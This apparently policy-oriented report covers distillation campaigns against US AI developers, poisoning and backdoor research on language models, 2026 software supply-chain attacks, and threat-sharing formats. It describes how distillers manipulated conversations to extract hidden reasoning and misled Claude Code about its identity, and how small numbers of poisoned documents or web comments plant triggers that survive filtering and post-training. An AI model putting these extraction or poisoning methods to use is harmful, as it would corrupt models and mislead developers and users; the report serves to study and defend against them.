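| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
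| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Anthropic could observe the prompts, the accounts and the timing directly. It said it had "high confidence" in naming the companies, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But it did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and used the disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

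A developer can't observe a rival's training, so it can only infer that the rival trained on its model's answers. The inference is strong for MiniMax because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's prompts also suggest training. DeepSeek used some of them to get replies about dissidents and party leaders that would get past a censor, which would be useful for training a model to avoid those subjects.

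Anthropic accused the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) described the complaint more broadly, as an allegation that they had "violated corporate law".

Google had reported a smaller case on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the language of the user's question. Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google spotted the attempt in real time and said it had protected the reasoning, so we can't judge from the number of prompts how much useful material the attacker got.

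Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts and named none of them. It also said that in 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracks. Google's report fits poorly with descriptions of distillation as a purely Chinese activity. CNAS builds that view into its definition of "adversarial distillation", which covers only copying for a foreign adversary or for companies under an adversary's jurisdiction. A Californian start-up could copy a model using the same kind of false accounts and not meet that definition.

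OpenAI wrote to US lawmakers on the same day as Google's report, accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to "free-ride" on OpenAI's models and those of other developers, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a newer campaign, first seen in early July. The operators manipulated conversations to make the model reproduce reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

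### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint advisory AA26-251A. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The White House had made a similar but more general accusation in April, in memorandum NSTM-4. The agencies also listed which models each company had used and for what.

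US agencies said Moonshot had distilled 18 US models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. StepFun spread its requests across employees' accounts, and MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. Several of the methods resemble ordinary commercial engineering. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes central systems that removed identifying data from requests and chose the cheapest route to each model.

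The agencies don't run these models, so much of their information about requests presumably came from the developers. Some of it overlaps with what Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours. The advisory adds three agencies' judgement and perhaps intelligence of their own, but it isn't fully independent confirmation of the companies' reports.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence writing, "likely" conventionally means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. Government awareness of the campaigns also does not mean the government ordered them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* likewise warned against "rounding up" the claim. CyberScoop went slightly further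 than the advisory when it reported that political leaders in Beijing had "tacitly encouraged" the practice.

The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's statement that its V3 model cost about $5.6 million to train, calling it misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure does understate the total, since it excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report. But the dates don't support a large role for most of the distillation described in the advisory.

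DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 the next month. Of the models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, only some versions of GPT-4 existed by then. Claude 3.7, GPT-5, Grok 4 and the rest came out later, so their answers could have improved later versions of V3 and R1 but not the original releases that made DeepSeek famous.

### Defences that can catch ordinary customers

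The agencies recommended that developers give worse answers to accounts they suspect, for instance by reducing the depth of the reasoning, without telling the users, who would move to another account. Developers should, however, tell legitimate safety researchers about any such change. Google already has defences that can worsen the performance of a student model, which is a model trained on another model's answers.

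Secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers could spoil their training set without revealing what the developer knows. The Next Web pointed out that an ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected also gets worse answers and has no way of finding out. A company running a large benchmark, or a business that sends the same kind of document thousands of times a day, can look much like a distiller.

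Anthropic has also restricted how API customers may alter earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers use such changes to make Claude print its reasoning, but that the changes also have legitimate uses. For several models, Anthropic applied the restriction only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. On its newest models the restriction applies to everyone, so some customers who did nothing wrong have had to rewrite their software.

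### How much did the copied answers help?

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the curated examples DeepSeek used in one stage of training R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed that by "orders of magnitude".

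A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly eight to 21 times as many. The three companies' shares were also unequal. DeepSeek made only about 1 percent of the exchanges, which would come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length. That is less than the R1 data set. The comparison works much better for MiniMax, which made about 80 percent of the exchanges. All these figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected and disclosed, so the true amounts could be far higher.

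CNAS also argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling models unless they benefited. That is reasonable, but the benefit could be small, because distillation is cheap enough that a company might do it for a slight improvement. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price at the time for text from its mid-range models, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, and resellers charge less.

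Other evidence is suggestive. Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation.

Measuring how much the copied answers help would require training the same model twice, once with them and once without. Whoever did this would need the Chinese company's base model, its private data and the collected answers, and CNAS estimates that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparisons of finished models are inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles. That could be because programming is easier to distil, or because Chinese companies have put their limited computing power into the skills that sell.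 CNAS concedes that it can't tell these explanations apart. Without the two training runs, the House Homeland Security Committee's conclusion in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on extraction is a judgement that could be wrong by a wide margin.

### The case for calling it theft

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft. People who take this view usually point out that the distiller broke the developer's terms, lied to get access, cost the developer money and used the results in place of its own research.

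The breach of terms is the easiest part to establish. Google forbids customers to distil Gemini without permission, and Anthropic forbids it for Claude. But a developer writes its own terms and can forbid almost anything in them. A customer who breaks them may owe damages without having committed theft.

Deception is more serious. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names gets a service the developer would have refused to sell them. If they use stolen credentials, a real customer may also be billed. Most people would call that fraud, and calling it theft would also be reasonable. The objection is that the deception is about getting access, whatever the person then uses it for. A programmer in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a reseller to fix a website tells the same lies as a distiller, but nobody proposes to sanction that programmer for stealing American AI.

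A developer whose model is copied through its public interface still has the model, and may even have been paid for every answer. Google notes that distillation doesn't normally threaten the confidentiality or reliability of the service for other users. But the developer does lose part of its lead, along with any customers who move to a cheaper imitation. Companies often lose customers to imitators, and the law usually allows it. The loss explains why developers want protection, but it doesn't show that anybody has taken their property.

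Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, argued in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind the United States "for 5 to 10% of the spend". That is a politician's estimate, and it is uncertain how much distillation contributes. Even if the estimate is right, saving on research by studying a competitor's product is not wrong in itself, which is why trade secret law has an exception for reverse engineering.

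The developers' argument is strongest when someone uses deception to try to get a model's hidden reasoning. A company can hardly claim that an answer it sold to a customer is a secret, but it does take measures to keep the reasoning secret, including encryption. The reasoning is also valuable partly because rivals can't see it. Someone who uses false accounts and manipulated conversations to extract it comes close to acquiring a trade secret by misrepresentation. Collecting millions of ordinary answers is harder to call theft, even though it may harm the developer more.

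### China's replies, and the developers' own training data

The day after the advisory, China's Commerce Ministry said that the accusations had no factual or legal grounds and that distillation was a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. The state-run China Daily had already objected to possible penalties in July, in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

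The ministry is right about distillation itself, and the US agencies agree. They wrote that the technique is legitimate and useful, but objected to the false accounts, the evasion of regional limits and the scale. The reported Chinese replies deny wrongdoing in general terms and don't explain the accounts that Anthropic traced to particular researchers. Anthropic could answer the denial by publishing some of the metadata, though that would also show distillers what to hide.

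Another objection is that if a developer may train on millions of books and web pages whose owners never agreed, it is hard to see why a rival may not train on answers from the developer's model. Authors, artists and news organisations are suing US developers for training models on their work without permission or payment, as both CyberScoop and The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* noted.

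That weakens the claim that training on another model's output is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse anyone's use of false accounts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US copyright case, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The ruling doesn't govern distillation, but by analogy, a court could accept that a company may train on a competitor's answers and still punish it for how it obtained them.

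### What the law offers, and the sanctions bill

Prosecutors could use existing laws to charge people for the deception involved. CNAS suggests that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. Payments for such credentials could count as money laundering. Copyright is less promising, because US law protects only works with a human author and a model generates the answers being copied.

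Reaching the people responsible is the greater difficulty. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its cloud. The service worked much like a transfer station, although its customers were making sexual deepfakes rather than training models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Operators in such places can close one company and open another faster than a US court can act. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), another think tank, concludes that computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated campaigns with state ties.

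The government could instead put the Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. It had not done so over distillation as of October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A listing might not stop distillation. CNAS notes that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat an AI model's answers as a controlled export, so a US developer might still be free to serve a listed company. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers to ban such services. It proposes sanctioning the resellers first, then the AI companies if they did not stop.

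Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), on 15 April 2026. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns against closed US models and publish a list of the foreign organisations behind them. The government could then add those organisations to the Entity List or sanction them, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill.

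The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

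The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's general approach but wants changes, beginning with a narrower definition of extraction. The current definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, so private companies could widen the offence by rewriting their terms. That would give them considerable influence over who can end up on a government sanctions list.

In October Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed a separate bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It contains no sanctions and would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on defending models against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. CyberScoop noted that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing on which open models depend.

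## How can a training pipeline be sabotaged, and who would notice?

Unlike copying a model, sabotage changes the model itself, and it succeeds only if the developer and its customers keep using the corrupted version. Researchers have shown that a few hundred planted documents can give a small model a hidden flaw, and in 2026 criminals repeatedly broke into software that AI developers rely on. But there is no public evidence that anyone, including a state, has corrupted the training of a frontier model.

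A developer can't take back stolen files, but if it discovers sabotage before release, it can delete the bad data, go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and train again. That is expensive, but the saboteur has gained little beyond the delay. So a saboteur usually has to stay hidden for much longer than a thief, through the rest of training, testing and months of use.

Some saboteurs might only want to delay a rival's model or make it worse. Banerjee, who writes about computing policy for the think tank IAPS, distinguishes this from "model subversion", in which the attacker plants a particular behaviour, such as a political bias, a secret loyalty to someone's interests, or a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger and act normally otherwise.

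### Where an attacker could get in

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly taken from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset to teach it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. Pretraining data is the easiest part of the pipeline to reach because anyone can put text on the web, though an attacker can't be sure that a developer will use any given page.

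Post-training data is harder for attackers to reach, but outside contractors write some of it, and a single dishonest contractor could supply a noticeable share of it. Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents using live websites, and a hostile page can mislead the agent being recorded.

Training software depends on free packages, many of them maintained by a few people each. A malicious update to one of these packages runs on every machine that installs it, with whatever access that machine has.

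Many companies start from a model that someone else has published. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned data sets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a poisoned model has learned to misbehave when its input includes a certain phrase, and it contains no malicious program of the kind that a security scanner may find hidden in a downloaded file.

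An insider with access to the training code could skip these routes and change a few lines to alter which data the model sees most often or which answers it gets rewarded for. The change could pass for a mistake. The insiders in the known cases took documents, and nobody has accused them of altering a model.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or just a certain number of documents. Earlier experiments had assumed a share, such as 0.1 percent. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because 0.1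 percent of a very large dataset is more than most attackers could write.

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each version three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

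Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. The team tested this by having the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the results. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

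When the training text contained 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text and a share more than 20 times higher of the smallest model's, yet the smallest model was no easier to corrupt. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training text.

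This result doesn't show that anyone could plant harmful behaviour in a deployed frontier model. Gibberish is a nuisance that users would notice, and it is easy to teach. Anthropic points out that earlier researchers found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing vulnerable code or ignoring safety rules. The team also tested its models straight after pretraining, whereas a commercial model then goes through post-training. When the team kept training another model on clean text, a planted tendency to switch from English to German slowly faded. A trillion-parameter model would also be nearly 80 times as large as the biggest one they tested.

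The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. Anthropic argues that getting documents included is the harder part for a real attacker, and that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

In a separate test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two finished models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey dangerous requests only when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack requires control over some of the fine-tuning data, and the team did not train the models on clean data afterward.

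### Does the poison survive the rest of training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a harmful behaviour and also used realistic further training. They pretrained three small models on poisoned web text, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's web address. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

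They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could turn up during normal work. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, when 0.1 percent of the pretraining text was poisoned.

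| Model size | File path containing the name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

So a backdoor can survive clean post-training, and in this experiment it survived better in larger models. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

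The 92.7 percent figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works, so an agent could reach it while obeying the trigger on only about 8 percent of tries. That rate is still dangerous in an agent that handles thousands of files, but it falls short of reliable control.

The 0.1 percent share came to about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, in a single run with the rare string, the success rate fell from 20 percent to 1.4 percent. So 2,500 documents produced a dangerous command only occasionally, while the earlier team had needed a tenth as many to produce gibberish reliably. If this kind of behaviour depends on the share of poisoned documents, poisoning a collection of 10 trillion tokens in the same way would take about 50 million documents. The experiment can't show whether it does, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text.

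The results in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 paper on attacks at successive stages of training, are more encouraging for developers. Poisoning about 90 of 24,500 fine-tuning examples, which a single contractor could write, made models answer harmful requests more than 90 percent of the time when the trigger was present. But a later round of clean training, in which the model learned which of two answers people preferred, deactivated the trigger.

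In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference, such as for Boeing over Airbus, instead of a trigger. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the training text in a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised how often it favoured the chosen company by 19 percentage points. Instruction training on clean data reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. A likely reason is that ordinary training data contains many examples that dilute a general preference but almost none that contradict a rule about one odd string or file path.

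### Getting past the filters

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They looked at about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the filters behind the open model Olmo 3. About 72 percent of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the filters:

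0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same training set. At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000. An automated commenting system could do that. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate leaves out spam controls that they couldn't see in the archived pages. Frontier developers also use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter.

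Filtering increases the number of poisoned documents an attacker must plant. If a filter catches 99 percent of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 25,000. Developers could also remove comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare an archived page with its earlier versions to see what was added.

Developers can also have another model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies, presumably because a competent rewrite preserves the meaning of the text. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a defence against backdoors too, partly because nobody yet knows how to reliably remove them from a model already in use.

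### The compromised packages of 2026

The real attacks of 2026 came through software. According to eSecurity Planet's *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack*, a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner, in the spring and stole credentials that let it publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a free package that connects programs to many developers' models. The malicious versions searched for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

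TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes. Programmers and automated systems download the package millions of times a day. Even at one million a day, that would be nearly 28,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

One victim was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data.

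The published accounts describe stolen data and mention no tampering, but the stolen material could help a saboteur. The Next Web (2026) reported that it may include several developers' rules for selecting and labelling data, along with personal details of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. A saboteur could use the rules to get bad examples past a developer's checks, and might use the personal details to impersonate or bribe someone who already writes examples.

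On 31 March 2026, hackers published two infected updates to Axios, a JavaScript package unrelated to the news outlet. Google's researchers linked the attack to a North Korean group (Axios, *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack*, 2026). One of the updates reached an automated system that OpenAI used to certify its Mac applications as genuine. An attacker who obtained the certificate used for this could have passed off a fake application as OpenAI's own. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of this happening (Axios, *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare*, 2026).

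OpenAI then began introducing controls against such attacks, including one that blocks recently published packages. Even a one-day delay would have stopped the LiteLLM versions. In May, before every machine had the controls, malicious versions of the TanStack packages infected two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories, and that the company found no altered software or stolen intellectual property.

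Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*, attributes this attack to TeamPCP as well and counts 84 malicious packages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, the attackers took over the project's own release system while it was building the software and released the packages through it. Checking that a package came from TanStack would therefore not have revealed that it was malicious.

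The attackers in these cases wanted credentials they could use or sell. A more patient attacker with the same access could have gone after training code or data. The Fireworks intruders of October 2026 came closer to this, since they reached customers' data sets and unfinished models, but the company has reported only that these were exposed, not that they were altered.

### Has a state done it?

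No state has been publicly shown to have sabotaged a frontier training run. The closest case is the suspected North Korean attack on Axios, which reached the system that signed OpenAI's Mac applications, not one that trained models. The group had previously targeted cryptocurrency, so it more likely wanted money than to corrupt AI.

States carry out sabotage of this general kind. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Banerjee suggests that we know of few such operations because, as with theft, both victims and attackers tend to keep quiet. The lack of public reports therefore neither proves that frontier models are uncorrupted nor gives evidence that somebody has corrupted one.

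The suspects include activists as well as states. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who openly want to spoil the data that models learn from.

### Why sabotage is hard to recognise

Thousands of companies had the same LiteLLM files and could inspect them. Someone quickly found the malicious code, and the bad versions were gone within hours. But only the developer can inspect a frontier model's training data and weights, so often nobody else can notice a problem. The developer's tests may also miss a backdoor, because Microsoft notes that a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

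The delay between poisoning and discovery makes sabotage harder to investigate. A developer might collect a poisoned page in January, train on it in the summer and release the model in the autumn. A customer might not encounter the trigger until the following year. By then the page may have disappeared, the contractor may have left and the company may have deleted the relevant access logs.

Even a developer that sees the bad behaviour may not recognise it as an attack. Models already make odd mistakes, and faulty chips, software bugs and poor data can spoil training without an attack. The developer could remove the suspect data and train again to tell sabotage from an ordinary defect, but at frontier scale that is too expensive to do on suspicion alone. With a theft, by contrast, a record of files leaving the network is often enough to start an investigation.

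Poisoned data is also hard to attribute. Investigators can match malicious code with a group's earlier work, but a poisoned comment is just text from an anonymous account, and the attacker can have a language model write it. A company that waited for proof of authorship might never report anything, but others would soon lose patience if it reported every suspicious defect as possible sabotage.

### What a victim could still share

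A warning can be useful without naming the attacker. After the LiteLLM attack, the most useful facts were two version numbers, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, because any company could search its machines for them in minutes. Companies can use file fingerprints in the same way to find a poisoned data set or model downloaded from a public site.

A developer that finds poisoned web text could share the addresses of the affected pages, the dates when the bad text was present and the accounts that posted it. If the poisoned data came from a contractor, the developer could share the batch numbers and dates. These lists are useful only to companies that have kept a record of what they trained on and when.

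Knowing the trigger is even more valuable. Finding 250 unknown documents among billions is nearly hopeless, but if the trigger is a rare string, a developer who knows it can find them with a simple text search. Searching for an ordinary trigger, such as a company's name, would return far too many harmless documents. In Hu and colleagues' attack, however, the poisoned documents also had to contain the web address of the malicious program, so a developer could search for that instead. Investigators could also try to find out who registered the address, which is one of the few clues to the attacker's identity that this kind of sabotage leaves.

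Companies can also share what worked in the clean-up. The security firm Sonatype advised LiteLLM's users to remove the bad versions, replace every credential that might have leaked and consider rebuilding affected machines from a known clean state, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Rebuilding a server may take a day, but the equivalent for a model is retraining it from a copy saved before the bad data arrived, which could take months. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked shared plans for responding to AI incidents, including supply-chain incidents, third among their priorities for cost-effectiveness.

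Some of these facts are dangerous to publish. Anyone who learns a working trigger can use it against every affected model that is still running, so a developer would want to tell other developers privately first. The Frontier Model Forum's members already have a category for reports of poisoning.

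## What do AI firms tell each other about attackers?

A developer that finds a poisoned web page or a network of false accounts can help other companies only if it gives them information they can act on. Security teams in other industries have exchanged warnings for decades, and AI developers can borrow their formats and labels. Six large US companies share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum has published the scope of their agreement, but very little about how often they use it or what it has achieved.

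### What a usable warning contains

Suppose a developer notices several hundred accounts sending variations of the same request. If it tells other companies only that it is "seeing suspicious traffic", they can do little in response. The invented warning below would give them something to search for.

| Part of the warning | Example |
|---|---|
| Trace | Requests from the address 203.0.113.24 that ask the model to grade Python programs and explain every step |
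| When the sender saw it | 3 to 9 November, mostly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC |
| Confidence | High that one operator controls the accounts, low that the operator works for a particular company |
| Context | About 300 accounts, opened within two days, which all moved to a new model on the day of its release |
| Suggested action | Search for the wording of the request, and have a person review any matches before closing accounts |
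| Limits on passing it on | Security staff at the receiving companies only |

The recipient can use the dates to work out which logs to search and how old the evidence is, and the context to judge whether it is a likely target. The sender should also rate its confidence in the trace separately from its confidence in the attribution. If one rating covers both, the recipient might take a guess about the culprit as fact, or ignore a good trace because the attribution looks weak.

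Warnings about ordinary hacking often contain most of these parts. In August 2026, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) posted an advisory about hackers who target defence contractors, communications companies, governments and universities. The advisory describes the hackers' activities, methods and infrastructure, and lists the most urgent steps to take. The indicators come in two downloadable files, one for malicious files and one for infrastructure, so security teams don't have to copy them by hand.

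A victim's report to the government can be much simpler. In an advisory on pro-Russian hacktivists, CISA asks victims for the date, time and place, the type of activity and equipment, the number of people affected, and a contact at the company. That is enough for an agency to open a case and call back, but another company couldn't use it to search its logs because it contains no trace of the attacker.

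### Labels, formats and a shared vocabulary

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that show how far recipients may share a warning. TLP:RED limits it to the people taking part in the exchange, TLP:AMBER to their organisations and clients, and TLP:GREEN to a wider community, such as an industry. Anyone may share a TLP:CLEAR warning.

The NSA, CISA and FBI marked their September 2026 advisory about distillation TLP:CLEAR, which means it can be shared publicly. The six companies they accused could therefore read it too, including its advice to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed. A distiller could respond by having new accounts start slowly, so a developer sharing its exact detection thresholds would choose a stricter label.

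STIX, short for Structured Threat Information Expression, is a standard format for warnings that software can read. It has fields for the trace of an attacker, the dates it is valid and a confidence score from 0 to 100, so a security tool can load a trace in seconds and drop it when it expires. Version 2.1 has standard entries for network addresses, files and user accounts but not for prompts, so developers who want to exchange prompts in this format have to agree on an extension.

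The US non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Each method has a name and a number, so companies that cite the same entry know they mean the same method. PromptRiskDB's *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude*, which appears to reproduce an ATLAS case study, breaks the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 into seven steps.

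The agencies used ATLAS in their September advisory, but SecureWorld notes that ATLAS lacked four of the tactics they had seen, including the pooled subscriptions and the central systems for routing requests. Companies can still warn each other about these tactics, but they have to describe them in their own words.

### Why addresses go stale and tactics last

An attacker can rent a new network address within minutes, and an honest customer may later get the old one. Suppose a distiller replaces 10 percent of its addresses every day. After a week, it would still use about 48 percent of the addresses on a shared list, and after a month about 4 percent. A warning delayed three weeks by legal review would be almost useless.

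Distillers can react even faster when a developer blocks them. NSA, CISA and the FBI describe systems that automatically switch to another route when one stops working, and others that test the quality of the model's answers for signs of a countermeasure. The distiller therefore also learns from a block which of its addresses or accounts the developer has discovered.

Some addresses also belong to innocent people. WaterISAC's *Defending Against China-Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices* describes attackers who hide behind other people's hacked equipment, such as home routers. It encourages members with advanced security teams to track the networks themselves and look for unusual connections from consumer addresses. A company that blocked every such address could lock out the households that own the routers.

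Attackers' tactics last longer than their addresses because tactics follow from what the attacker wants. A distiller needs many answers about a limited range of skills and has to get around restrictions on location and use. It can change addresses cheaply, but sending fewer requests, or hiding them among irrelevant ones, makes the training set slower and more expensive to collect.

The agencies therefore recommend watching behaviour, such as how much an account uses compared with what it pays, or whether a supposedly individual account sends as many requests as a large company. But honest customers can behave the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on adversarial distillation, published in February 2026, describes several ways to extract a model's reasoning and notes that each also has harmless uses. For example, a distiller may ask a model to grade an answer and explain the grade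 in full, and so may researchers who use models to evaluate other models.

### How many of the alarms are false?

Even an accurate indicator can produce mostly false alarms if few accounts are abusive. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A rival gives it a list of network addresses that matches 80 percent of the abusive accounts and 0.5 percent of the honest ones. The list would flag 800 abusive accounts and about 5,000 honest ones.

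The list correctly flags 800 abusive accounts. It also flags 0.5 percent of 999,000 honest accounts, which is 4,995. The share of flagged accounts that are really abusive is therefore

800 ÷ (800 + 4,995) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent

If the developer closed every account on the list, it would shut out more than six honest customers for each distiller.

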